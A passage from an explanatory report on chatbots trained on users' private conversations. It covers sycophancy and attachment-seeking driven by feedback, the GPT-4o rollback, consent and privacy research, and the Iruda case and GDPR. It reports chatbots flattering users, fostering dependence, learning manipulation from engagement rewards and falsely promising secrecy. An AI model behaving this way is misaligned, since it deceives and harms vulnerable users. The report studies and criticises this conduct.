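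*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave a thumbs-up at an above-average rate to Claude.ai conversations that had moderate or severe potential to disempower them. In a separate test on artificial prompts, a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes chose the more disempowering reply. The paper acknowledges that people may simply want to defer to an AI, but a company that trained on these ratings would reinforce that wish without checking whether users later regretted it.

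### The GPT-4o update

An OpenAI update in April 2025 showed more clearly how user ratings can affect a major product. The company finished releasing the update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI listed emotional over-reliance among the risks.

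The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, called it "risky" to include thumbs-up data at all, in comments collected in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*.

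OpenAI's account doesn't prove that the ratings caused the sycophancy. The same update changed how the model used memory and added newer data, and OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that this happens broadly.

The release process failed too. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI relied on their judgment. Its pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy or, yet, its research on emotional reliance. The company has since promised to let concerns about a model's personality block a release, even when user tests are positive.

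### What a model learns by imitation

A chatbot can become sycophantic without any user feedback. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style without changing their meaning or facts, then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies.

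The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style, and errors mostly stayed level or fell. Users' messages were identical in both versions, so the style of the replies made the difference. The conversations were not especially intimate, and the researchers suspect that emotionally charged ones might have a larger effect. Their experiment suggests that models can learn sycophancy by imitating warm replies. It doesn't show that models learn it from what users confide, and it did not test whether the warm models tried to keep people talking.

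In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) offer the most direct evidence against blaming feedback for sycophancy. They tested three open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, after each stage of training. On three sycophancy tests, versions trained only to imitate example answers scored at least 92% as high as versions also trained on preferences. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five.

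One of the tests measures social sycophancy, such as validating a person who has behaved badly. Scores rose from 41–53% before fine-tuning to 75–84% after training on example answers. The earlier scores are less reliable because a model that hasn't yet learned to chat needs a different kind of prompt. Yang and colleagues also searched the training data for examples that activated an internal pattern linked to sycophancy. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets came from the training on example answers. Yang and colleagues argue that developers, who choose those examples, may bear more responsibility for sycophancy than users and their preferences.

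This is good evidence that removing user feedback wouldn't remove sycophancy, but weaker evidence about what feedback does in a companion app, because these open models were not trained on whether customers stayed, returned or sent hearts. A developer who adds such a reward could get a different result, as OpenAI apparently did. The tests also cover only agreement and flattery, and a chatbot could score well on both while still making it hard for users to end a conversation.

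### Causes outside training

Some attachment-seeking behaviour may come from the system prompt, the instructions a company places before every conversation. When OpenAI noticed the trouble with GPT-4o, it changed the system prompt before the full withdrawal, and says this was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly. Ibrahim and colleagues found that telling a model to be warm had effects similar to warmth training, though smaller and less consistent. *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026) uses prompts to steer models towards different attachment styles, based on a questionnaire psychologists use to assess adults' relationships.

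Training can make chatbots follow such instructions more closely. During Meta's project, the rate at which characters followed their instructions rose from 59.2% to 84.8%. A user who creates a jealous girlfriend character will get a more convincing one from the later model, even if nothing in its training favoured jealousy.

A product's basic design can also attract attachment. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) argues that companions elicit unusually strong attachment because they combine apparent empathy, validation and a lack of judgement with constant availability. He adds that they can make people want to look after them, which gives users another reason to return. Training affects how empathetic a chatbot sounds, but its constant availability doesn't depend on training.

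Companies can select for attachment-seeking without training a chatbot on anyone's words, by testing several models and releasing the one that people use most. Across ten Meta models, the average score from Han and colleagues' love predictor had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in actual love reactions, so Meta could use the score to decide which model to release. Chai changed which replies users saw without altering the chatbot. Someone who opts out of training could still end up with a chatbot that a company chose because it kept other people talking.

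Lonely people may also be more likely to choose a companion app and to depend on it. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) found that participants expressed dependency after telling a chatbot about their problems and receiving support, so an ordinary kind reply may be enough. Such differences among users are a serious problem for interview studies like Vecchione and colleagues', which recruited people who already relied on chatbots. They can't explain the gains in Meta's tests, where the company assigned users to versions at random, but those tests measured engagement, not attachment. Heavy users may also influence later models more than others do, because someone who talks for four hours a night produces many more reactions to learn from than someone who talks for ten minutes.

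### Rewarding what helps people later

One response is that companies have been rewarding the wrong thing. A thumbs-up records how someone feels in the moment, but a developer could instead ask users a month later which conversations had helped. Suppose 70% of people preferred the clinging reply at the time, but a month later 70% said the other reply would have been better for them. If the two judgements counted equally, they would cancel out, and the chance of the clinging reply would stay at its original 50% after training. If the later judgement counted double, that chance would fall to about 16%.

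The later judgement is hard to obtain. After a month, the man may not remember which reply persuaded him to ring Marta, and many other things will have affected how he feels. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict from a single reply. Retention is also a poor measure of benefit, since someone who has become dependent will return every day, while someone whose problem is solved may not return.

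Rewarding longer-term outcomes could make manipulation more effective. A chatbot rewarded for what people say a month later could learn to influence what they say. Williams and colleagues found no significant increase in harm when they trained over conversations of up to ten steps instead of one or two, but they attributed this to unstable training. They expect better training methods to produce more effective manipulation if the feedback is still easy to exploit.

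Developers can also change the examples that a model imitates. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on replies that are warm but honest, such as those of skilled therapists. Anthropic tried something similar with its artificial scenarios about relationship advice. To reduce attachment-seeking, the examples could show a chatbot accepting a goodbye or suggesting that the user ring a friend. A company could easily undo this by rewarding longer sessions in the next stage of training.

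Correcting a chatbot that seeks attachment can hurt its users. A participant in Vecchione and colleagues' study had built a romantic companion on GPT-4o and said that OpenAI "lobotomized" the companion when it withdrew the model. This is a reason to catch the behaviour before release, when no users are attached yet.

### An experiment to separate content from feedback

The feedback hypothesis has better support. In the Chai, Meta and simulated-user experiments, changing the reward changed either the chatbot's replies or how long people stayed, and the GPT-4o episode fits this pattern. No comparable experiment shows that intimate content alone makes a chatbot seek attachment. For sycophancy, the evidence on imitation is at least as strong as the evidence on feedback, but it points to the example replies developers choose rather than to what users confide.

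A company may try to protect users by leaving their intimate conversations out of its fine-tuning data. But if it still counts the ratings and return visits those conversations produce, it keeps the more likely cause of the chatbot seeking attachment.

A direct test would train four versions of the same model, two on intimate conversations and two on ordinary ones of similar length. Within each pair, one version would be rewarded for keeping users talking and the other only for the quality of its replies, as judged by people with no stake in engagement. The table shows how much attachment-seeking behaviour each hypothesis predicts.

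| Conversations | Reward | If content is the cause | If feedback is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Quality | Low | Low |
| Intimate | Quality | High | Low |
| Ordinary | Continued use | Low | High |
| Intimate | Continued use | High | High |

If only the last version clung, it would take both causes together to produce clinging. All four versions should have the same system prompt, persona and memory settings. A fifth version, trained on the intimate conversations with any clinging replies rewritten, would show whether a model learns to cling from the user's messages or the chatbot's replies. To find the replies to rewrite, researchers could use persona vectors, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to a character trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to use these vectors to flag individual training examples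 that are likely to shift a model's personality.

The researchers could first test the models on simulated users, using the method from *CoMPASS* (2026). In this method, a simulated user becomes steadily more dependent on the chatbot over a long conversation, first deferring to it on small matters, then asking it to confirm that relying on it is reasonable, and finally having trouble deciding anything without it. In a control version, the user avoids becoming dependent. A model that encourages dependence only in the first version would be responding to a vulnerable user, while one that does so in both would be seeking attachment unprompted.

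Simulated users can't show whether real people become attached, so a trial would eventually need volunteers, randomly assigned to the versions and followed for weeks. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship by directly adjusting the model's internal activity. One sign of attachment it measured was whether people said goodbye to the chatbot. Relationship-seeking affected this only in the study with repeated exposure, and the effect was greatest when the chatbot was moderately relationship-seeking. A trial that used a single session, or compared only the least and most relationship-seeking versions, could have missed the effect.

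A trial like this would deliberately expose some people to a chatbot that might make them dependent. Researchers would need to exclude people at high risk, watch for distress and give everyone an easy way to stop. Companies that already run week-long engagement tests on their customers could begin with less risk by measuring attachment in those tests and publishing the results.

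## Do users really consent?

Researchers running a trial would tell volunteers what they were testing and ask whether they wanted to take part. A company that trains on chats by default treats anyone who doesn't change the settings as having agreed.

Much depends on whether that counts as consent. In *Murky Consent*, the law professor Daniel Solove (2024) quotes the philosopher Heidi Hurd's remark that consent turns "a theft into a gift". If the man with the relapse consented, he gave the company his message to help improve its chatbot; otherwise, the company took it from him.

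### A click in January, a crisis in June

Solove calls consent meaningful when people are informed, free from coercion and undue manipulation, and able to weigh the costs and benefits. Under European data protection law, consent must also be specific, and people should be able to withdraw it. Regulators have detailed tests for these conditions, which also make sense as an ordinary moral standard.

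Suppose the man opened his account in January to get help with a spreadsheet. He accepted the terms without reading them and never looked at the settings. The Saturday he drank was five months later, in June.

Many chatbot users probably haven't seen what companies publish about training on their conversations. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed 906 British adults who used chatbots at least once a week. About 54% did not know that companies could use their data to improve a model, and another 10.5% believed that this didn't happen. Only 14% knew that they could opt out. The survey dates from summer 2024, and awareness has probably grown since, partly because Anthropic asked its existing users in 2025 to choose whether to opt out.

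Even people who have heard of training may not understand what they are agreeing to. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. Thirteen never read privacy policies, and 17 had only vague ideas about how companies stored or used what they said. Seven believed that rules such as HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, protected their conversations, but HIPAA covers certain health providers and their business partners, not most chatbots. One woman had signed confidentiality papers with her therapists and clicked "agree" on ChatGPT's terms assuming they contained the same promise. The terms allowed uses of her conversations that she thought they forbade. Someone who makes that mistake hasn't consented to training, though a study of 21 people can't show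 how common such mistakes are.

The man's consent also wasn't specific. As far as he knew in January, he was letting the company see questions about spreadsheets, but the same click covered his later conversations about a relapse. It may also have covered later versions of the terms, since companies usually reserve the right to change them. Solove compares agreeing to such terms to signing a blank check and cites an analysis of 122 leading websites, all of which reserved that right.

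Voluntariness is the part of consent that default-on training satisfies best. Ten of the people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed said professional help was unaffordable or otherwise out of reach, but having no good alternative doesn't by itself make a choice involuntary. A patient who needs an operation can still consent to it. The choice would be much less free if the company helped only users who allowed training. ChatGPT and Claude users can refuse training and keep the service, while Gemini users generally have to give up their saved history. Some people doubt that refusing works. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about harm from AI, quotes one person who said their privacy settings reverted after every major update. Another said that when they tried to opt out, the platform asked for screenshots showing that its AI models had their personal information.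 Neither complaint is clearly about a chatbot, and both give only the user's side, but they help explain the distrust.

In January the man was sober and capable of making a decision, but he didn't know what he would later disclose. By the time he knew, in June, it was late, he had been drinking, and he was ashamed, so he was in no state to judge well or look for a training setting. Any system of consent faces this difficulty, including those with more polite requests.

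Users can withdraw consent only in part. They can turn training off and delete a conversation, but they can't remove it from a model that has already trained on it.

His click in January was probably valid consent to an ordinary software service, but it is very hard to see it as consent to training on his conversations about the relapse.

### What users believe and want

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. Of these, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, which put them above emails but below texts and phone calls. Asked whether they expected their chats to stay private, respondents gave an average answer of 40, on the disagreeing side of a scale where 50 was neutral and 100 was strong agreement. Yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 27% had used it for mental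 health support, and 21% had talked about personal relationships.

Interviews by Kwesi and colleagues suggest that people may go on confiding in AI even when they mind how companies use their conversations. Eleven of the 21 participants took no steps to protect themselves, and seven of these said that immediate relief outweighed a distant risk. Five thought that precautions were pointless, and giving up on refusing for that reason is different from agreeing.

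Tran and colleagues also showed each respondent 30 short scenarios in which an outside organization received their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied seven details, such as the recipient and its purpose, and respondents rated the appropriateness of each scenario from 0 to 100. Scenarios in which nobody had informed the user scored about 4 points lower than those in which someone had asked for consent. Leaving in identifying information lowered scores by another 2 points. There was no detectable difference between hospitals and insurance companies as recipients, or between medical and commercial purposes.

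The researchers conclude that people care most about procedures such as consent and anonymization. But the effects were small, and telling users about the collection did about as well as asking them. Asking made the sharing slightly less objectionable to these users, but even in the baseline scenario, where a hospital asked for consent first and received anonymized conversations, the estimated rating was only 41, below neutral.

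Some people find a chatbot more private than a person. Several respondents in *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots for personal advice, valued being able to talk before they had come out to anyone. Another liked chatbots in general but would not discuss his gender or sexual orientation with one, because he feared it was linked to a government that was tracking transgender people. If they all use a chatbot with the default settings, the company records the same permission from each.

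Kwesi and colleagues (2026) tested the training opt-out. They asked 354 American adults who used chatbots for emotional support to imagine a new chatbot with one particular privacy control. Participants rated how the control would affect their willingness to use the chatbot and how protected they would feel. The table compares some of the controls with a button for deleting a conversation. A value of 0.31 means the odds of a higher rating were about a third of those for the delete button.

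| Control | Willingness to use the chatbot | Feeling protected |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a conversation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Delete the account and all data | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| Anonymous chat, not saved to history | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Turn memory on or off | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Opt out of training | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Process everything on the user's device | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Kwesi and colleagues found that the opt-out did much worse than a delete button, but it might still have been better than nothing. They sometimes describe it as reducing willingness and protection, which their figures don't show. In written answers, participants explained why it did badly. One couldn't tell whether training affected "only my chatbot or everyone's chatbot". Others hadn't thought about training until they read about the opt-out, and then worried that their words would turn up in strangers' chats even if they opted out.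 Twenty-four objected to companies profiting from their distress, and one resented "giving out valuable data for free". Only 14% of those shown the opt-out had ever used one for emotional conversations, compared with 46% for deletion.

About a third of participants doubted that privacy controls in general would work as promised. Almost as many said that controls, particularly deletion, would help them speak more honestly, and forty people said both. If controls encourage people to disclose more, a control with hidden exceptions may leave them worse off than having no control.

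### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy explains why people can willingly tell a chatbot something and still object to what happens next. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argues that privacy depends on whether information moves in a way that suits its setting. A patient expects a doctor to tell a specialist about an illness but would be appalled if the doctor sold the same facts to a marketing company.

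*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes each flow of information by five features: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the conditions under which the information moves). The table applies these features to the man's relapse.

| Feature | Telling a counsellor | Asking a chatbot | Training on the chat |
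|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The man | The man | The company's storage and training systems |
| Recipient | The counsellor | The company that runs the chatbot | Developers, possibly reviewers, and a model that serves everyone |
| Subject | The man and Marta | The man and Marta | The man and Marta |
| Information | The relapse and who paid for treatment | The same | The same, perhaps without names |
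| Transmission principle | In confidence | To get an answer | Under terms he accepted in January |

The man chose to ask the chatbot, but training sends the facts he shared to new recipients under different conditions. His choice to ask is therefore weak evidence that training is appropriate.

The theory is harder to apply when people disagree about a setting's rules. Participants in the 2026 study compared chatbots to a locked diary and to a therapist, which suggest different rules. Tran and colleagues' results also fit the theory poorly, because it predicts that people will care who receives their chats and why. The researchers suggest that people may object to nearly all sharing, or that the scenarios missed the distinctions that matter to them. Respondents may also have stopped noticing some of the details after a dozen scenarios in which seven of them changed.

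In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) argues that where the rules for an online activity are unsettled, we should start from those already established in the part of social life it comes from. On that view, a conversation about a relapse should follow rules much like those of health care, even if the next conversation is about a spreadsheet. Training could still be allowed, since doctors also learn from their patients' cases, but it would require protections comparable to those in health care.

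Those protections matter more than the form the patient signs. Nissenbaum points out that patients rarely understand the risks of an operation in detail. They sign because they trust a system that includes years of medical training, certification, professional codes and oversight by other doctors. She writes that consent online has to "carry the entire weight of expectation". I think this is the best answer to the complaint that critics hold chatbots to a higher standard than hospitals.

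### The limits of managing your own privacy

Solove (2013), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, criticizes privacy self-management, in which the law tries to protect people by giving them rights and leaving them to weigh the harms and benefits. Some of its problems come from people's limited attention and poor judgement, but others would remain even if everyone were diligent and rational.

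One problem is the number of companies. Someone who uses three chatbots has three sets of terms and settings to follow, along with those of every other service they use. Another is that harm often comes from combining pieces of information, as with the bakery and the wedding. People also can't weigh uses that nobody has thought of yet. When the man clicked in January, even the company may not have known which models it would train in the autumn or what attackers could extract from them.

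Clearer notices don't solve this, because of what Nissenbaum calls the transparency paradox. A notice that describes every use and exception is too long for people to read, while a short one leaves out details that could change their decision. "We may use your chats to improve our models" is easy to understand, but it omits that rating a single reply can override an opt-out for the whole conversation, and that a contractor may read the text.

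Solove describes a "consent dilemma" in which the law can either rely on choices that mean little or overrule people for their own good. He doesn't conclude that governments should make all these decisions, because some people are glad to trade their data for a free service, and a law that stopped them would take away more of their freedom than a bad consent screen does.

### Problems that a better screen won't solve

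Marta never accepted any terms, but her brother told the chatbot her name, that she had paid for his treatment, and that he was deceiving her. Researchers call this interdependent privacy because one person's choices affect what others learn about someone else. *IDP-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models handle such cases, describes a journalist in the WildChat collection who pasted in other people's WhatsApp messages to get help with an article.

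Users can't reasonably be required to get permission from everyone they mention. The woman with the violent husband can't ask him whether she may describe what he does, and she may badly need to talk about it. But she can get advice without the company training on what she says, so her need to talk justifies the conversation and not the training. In Nissenbaum's example, you confide in a friend about your troubled marriage, and the friend tells others. You would be right to feel angry, even though you had every right to confide in the friend. Even if the woman agrees to training, her children haven't, and she may not have thought about them when she agreed. A company could reduce the problem by removing details about other people by default, although, as with the bakery, the remaining story may still identify them.

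A chatbot can also undermine an accurate consent screen by promising secrecy. Suppose the man asks, before he types anything about Saturday, whether this will stay between them, and the chatbot says it will. The model generates that answer because it resembles what a kind listener would say. The model has no control over what the company stores, who reads it or what later models train on. But the man will give that direct answer in June far more weight than the terms he skipped in January.

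Kwesi and colleagues found in their interviews that people confused a chatbot's humanlike empathy with humanlike accountability, so some may infer a promise of secrecy even when the chatbot hasn't made one. One man expected Gemini to follow the same privacy rules as a counsellor. It's unclear how often chatbots explicitly promise secrecy, but companies could test for this as they do for dangerous advice. A truthful chatbot would say that the company keeps the conversation and may train on it, and would tell the user how to stop that. If a chatbot has promised secrecy, the company should leave the conversation out of training, because it would be unfair to hold a user to terms that the company's own product had contradicted.

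Difficulty of withdrawing doesn't by itself invalidate consent, because people can validly consent to things they can't reverse, such as surgery. But the less someone can undo later, the more certain we should be that they understood and agreed at the start. That is why doctors use a more thorough consent process for an operation than for a blood test. Training on conversations by default relies on the weakest form of agreement, even though it is hard to undo.

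Companies could ease this problem by waiting, say, sixty days before training on any conversation. The man could then delete Saturday's message on Sunday and know that no model had learned from it. The delay would probably make little difference to training, since most conversations would be nearly as useful two months later. It would also suit participants in the 2026 study, who trusted deletion more than any promise about training. It wouldn't help someone who regretted a disclosure a year later.

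### The case for training by default

A defender of the current system can point out that users of the leading chatbots can opt out, and that anyone who cares a great deal about privacy can find the setting in a few minutes. A stranger is very unlikely to extract one person's confession from a large model, while the benefits of training could reach millions of people, including others trying to tell their families about a relapse.

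Some users hope that sharing their struggles will help others. Five of the 21 people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed spoke freely partly for this reason, and one said she didn't want other people "to go through everything that I've gone through". An opt-in rule would exclude the data of users who feel this way but never open the settings.

Relying on volunteers could also make the data less representative. Kwesi and colleagues cite research showing that mental health datasets depend on people willing to volunteer sensitive information, and may miss marginalized or especially private people. The transgender man who fears the government and the man hiding his relapse, for example, are unlikely to volunteer. A chatbot trained only on volunteers' conversations could serve such people worse.

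This last argument is serious but weaker than it looks. Training by default also loses people who opt out or keep quiet because they don't trust the company. Medical researchers face the same problem and deal with it by recruiting more widely and adjusting their samples, not usually by enrolling patients who haven't noticed the consent form. Users can only express a choice through an opt-out if they know about it, and in Grosse and Ebert's survey, one in seven did.

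The risk may well be low and the benefit wide, but that isn't evidence that anyone agreed. It supports a different claim, that some uses of private conversations are worthwhile enough to go ahead without consent. Societies accept the use of private information without consent for some purposes, such as tracking infectious disease, usually with public rules and outside oversight. A company that wants to rely on this argument should make it openly and accept similar oversight, rather than treat a click in January as consent.

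### Other ways of asking

Requiring users to opt in, as Anthropic did until 2025, would fix the worst feature of the current system, in which silence counts as consent. But Solove argues that opt-ins fail too, because people still don't understand the risks and soon tire of requests from thousands of organizations. An opt-in that covered only ordinary conversations, with a separate request for intimate ones, would come closer to specific consent.

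Nine of the 21 people whom Kwesi and colleagues interviewed wanted chatbots to recognize when a conversation turned to mental health and offer privacy options at that point. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) tested a similar idea with ten computer science students, using a copy of ChatGPT's interface. When a student tried to send a message containing personal details, such as names or addresses, a panel appeared that highlighted them, offered to remove or disguise them, and gave a shortcut to the training opt-out. The students protected more information and used the opt-out more with the panel than without it, when they concentrated on their tasks and showed little concern for privacy.

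That is encouraging, but the students were summarizing documents and writing emails with made-up data. A panel that interrupted the man at midnight would ask him to decide at the worst moment, and it might stop him from asking for help. Participants in the 2026 study complained about extra login steps for this reason, and one said that logging in takes more energy "when you're depressed".

A company could instead ask for consent after the conversation. In *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews, a subject some might find embarrassing. One group could not edit their answers, another could edit them freely at the end, and a third could edit them with help from an AI that pointed out identifying details. The AI's suggestions reduced the number of identifying details without significantly harming the quality of the answers.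 People who edited freely sometimes added new disclosures. All three groups reported feeling similarly in control, so a company can't tell from users' sense of control whether a design protects them.

This approach would suit the man better. The chatbot would answer him on Saturday night without interrupting. A few days later, the company would show him the conversation with the identifying details marked and ask whether it could use the rest for training. If he didn't reply, it would leave the conversation out. He would then know what he had disclosed and be in a fit state to decide. The company would have to ask rarely, perhaps only about conversations it particularly wanted, or he would go back to clicking without reading. It would also have to ask discreetly, since Marta could see a notification about his relapse.

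Excluding intimate topics altogether would spare him the decision, but such conversations would still be hard to recognize, and the rule would turn away people who want to contribute. In Tran and colleagues' scenarios, respondents also objected to the sharing of work conversations about as much as conversations about health or relationships. A company that protected only a list of sensitive topics might therefore still do something its users disliked.

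Paying people for their conversations would answer the complaint that they give their data away for free, and it would require them to agree to the sale. Tran and colleagues asked respondents whether they would give a chatbot access to various kinds of data in return for a subscription worth $200 a month. Willingness to share chat history averaged 61 out of 100, compared with 25 for email, but answers varied widely and the question didn't mention training. Payment also puts the most pressure on people who need the money. Some of Vecchione and colleagues' interviewees had turned to chatbots because they couldn't afford $200 for therapy, and they would find it hard to refuse that amount for their transcripts. Sellers would also be paid for other people's secrets, such as Marta's.

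### Duties that apply even when people agree

Solove proposes that the law stop pretending people have fully consented. Companies could treat a click as what he calls murky consent, a weak and limited permission that regulators could overturn. They would have to ask for it appropriately, respect users' reasonable expectations and avoid unreasonable risks. They would also owe users a duty of loyalty, which broadly means not using people's data against their interests. In an earlier summary of his views, Solove suggested that the law should focus more on later uses of data and less on its collection, when people know least.

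Requiring companies to be loyal to their users would limit practices that a consent screen can't. A company might train on the man's conversation so that its chatbot gives safer answers about relapse. It might also treat his four late-night visits that week as a sign that the chatbot's replies were working, and train it to give more replies like those. He accepted the same terms for both. A loyal company could do the first with suitable protection for him and Marta, but it would have to give up the second if he was coming back because the replies had made him dependent.

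A duty to act in users' interests would protect people who never read the terms, and lawmakers could extend it to third parties. But it is vague. Almost any training could improve the product in some way, and a company would be tempted to decide that whatever it wanted to do was in its users' interests. Someone outside the company would need to see which conversations it used, what it rewarded in training, and what happened to the people who kept coming back.

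## What does the law require for adults' conversations?

The case closest to the man's situation comes from South Korea, where the Seoul company Scatter Lab built a chatbot from couples' private messages. The company relied on a vague phrase in its privacy policies, and the country's privacy regulator had to decide whether that phrase amounted to consent.

### Iruda

Scatter Lab ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, which analysed conversations that users submitted from KakaoTalk, a popular messaging app, and offered dating advice. In December 2020 the company launched Iruda (Lee Luda), a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* reports that Iruda attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in less than a month.

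Scatter Lab used the couples' messages in Iruda in two ways. Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* reports that the company trained the model on about 9.4 billion sentences from some 600,000 users, without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses. The company also put about 100 million sentences by women in their twenties into a database from which Iruda picked its replies, so people chatting with Iruda were reading sentences that real women had written in private.

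Personal details soon appeared in Iruda's replies. Kang, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*, mentions phone numbers and addresses, and Choi, in *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection*, describes reports of exposed names and bank account numbers. Today's chatbots compose their replies word by word, so they would have to memorize such details to reveal them. Iruda only had to pick an existing sentence that contained them, so the case is weak evidence of how often trained models leak personal details. It is much stronger evidence about consent, because the regulator objected to the training as well as the database.

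Scatter Lab admitted that it had not specifically told users about the new use. But it maintained that there was "no legal issue" with their consent, Cho reported in *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy*. Both apps' privacy policies said that the company could use the information for "new service development". According to Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*, the company also argued that the data was safe because it had de-identified the sentences and stored them separately from one another, and because the model had learned only patterns, which it held as vectors (lists of numbers).

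The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) rejected the argument about consent in April 2021. It found that the phrase "new service development" did not allow people logging in to a dating-advice app to anticipate that their messages would be used for Iruda. Scatter Lab had therefore used the messages beyond the purpose for which it collected them. This was one of eight violations, which also included using information about people's sex lives without separate consent and keeping the data of users who had left.

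The company had also published code and 1,431 of the KakaoTalk sentences on GitHub. The sentences contained 22 first names and 34 references to places. Scatter Lab said its software had automatically removed real names but missed some.

Today's chatbot companies are in a stronger position than Scatter Lab in one respect. OpenAI, for example, tells users that it trains on their chats, and the training improves the kind of product they already use. But the PIPC asked what users could anticipate, and someone who opened an account for help with a spreadsheet would have had trouble anticipating that their chats would one day include a confession.

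### The penalty and the lawsuit

The PIPC imposed a penalty of 103.3 million won, then about $92,900. That comes to roughly 170 won, or 15 US cents, for each person whose messages Scatter Lab used.

About 300 people joined the first round of a lawsuit. Scatter Lab had promised to destroy Iruda's database and model after the investigation, so the plaintiffs, who feared losing their evidence, asked the court to preserve the databases. On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled in the users' favour. Hogan Lovells' *South Korea*, a law firm's case summary, says the court found no clear, meaningful consent. The court also rejected the defences that Scatter Lab had sufficiently pseudonymized the data and that the training was "scientific research", which would not have required consent.

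The court awarded each affected user between 100,000 won ($73) and 400,000 won, according to *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (Lee, 2025). If 300 people received the maximum, they would get 120 million won in total, more than the regulator's penalty for all 600,000 people. Scatter Lab appealed, and there appears to be no public decision yet, so the judgment could still change.

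South Korea has loosened the rule that Scatter Lab broke. On 20 August 2026 the National Assembly passed an amendment that lets companies use lawfully collected personal information to develop AI, even if they collected it for another purpose. According to the PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026), they may do so if pseudonymized or anonymized data would not be enough, or if the development is in the public interest and needs the information. The PIPC must review each use, and a company handling sensitive data must first assess the risks. The amendment takes effect six months after promulgation.

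After that, a company in Scatter Lab's position could apply to the regulator instead of asking its users, provided it had collected the messages lawfully. How well this protects people will depend on how strictly the PIPC reviews applications. It plans a quicker process for technologies similar to those it has already reviewed.

### A lawful basis in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies that offer services to people in the EU, wherever those companies are based. If the man with the relapse lives in Lyon, the company needs a lawful basis for everything it does with his message, and a basis for one purpose doesn't automatically cover another.

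The company can rely on its contract with the user to process his messages when it answers him, because he asked for an answer. Training on those messages is a separate purpose and isn't needed to answer him, so the realistic legal bases for it are consent and legitimate interests.

Consent requires a clear, active choice. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Planet49* (2019) that a pre-ticked box doesn't count, and a training setting that is on by default is hard to distinguish from one. A company that trains by default therefore has to rely on legitimate interests, which allow it to use personal data without consent if it passes a three-step test.

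1. The company must have a lawful, clearly defined interest. Teaching a chatbot to respond more safely to people who have relapsed would qualify.
2. It must need the data for that purpose. If artificial conversations would work about as well, it doesn't need the man's. Anthropic's work on relationship advice suggests that they sometimes might.
3. The man's interests and rights must not outweigh the company's interest. This depends partly on what he could reasonably expect, how sensitive the message is and what the company does to protect him.

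In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) accepted that companies can pass this test when they develop AI. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* notes that the board gave examples of measures that could help. One is to leave a reasonable period between collecting data and training on it, so that people have time to exercise their rights. Another is to let people opt out before training begins, without giving a reason. A sixty-day wait would fit the first suggestion well, but an opt-out setting fits the second badly if giving a thumbs-up can override it.

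Sending conversations to another company's model also needs a lawful basis. In June 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a complaint about the dating company Bumble, which used ChatGPT to write opening messages for users. According to the Tech Justice Law Project's *June 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025), the complaint alleges that Bumble shared data with OpenAI without adequate consent or a legitimate interest. Many companion and wellness apps also run on other companies' models and would face the same question.

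### Health and sex life

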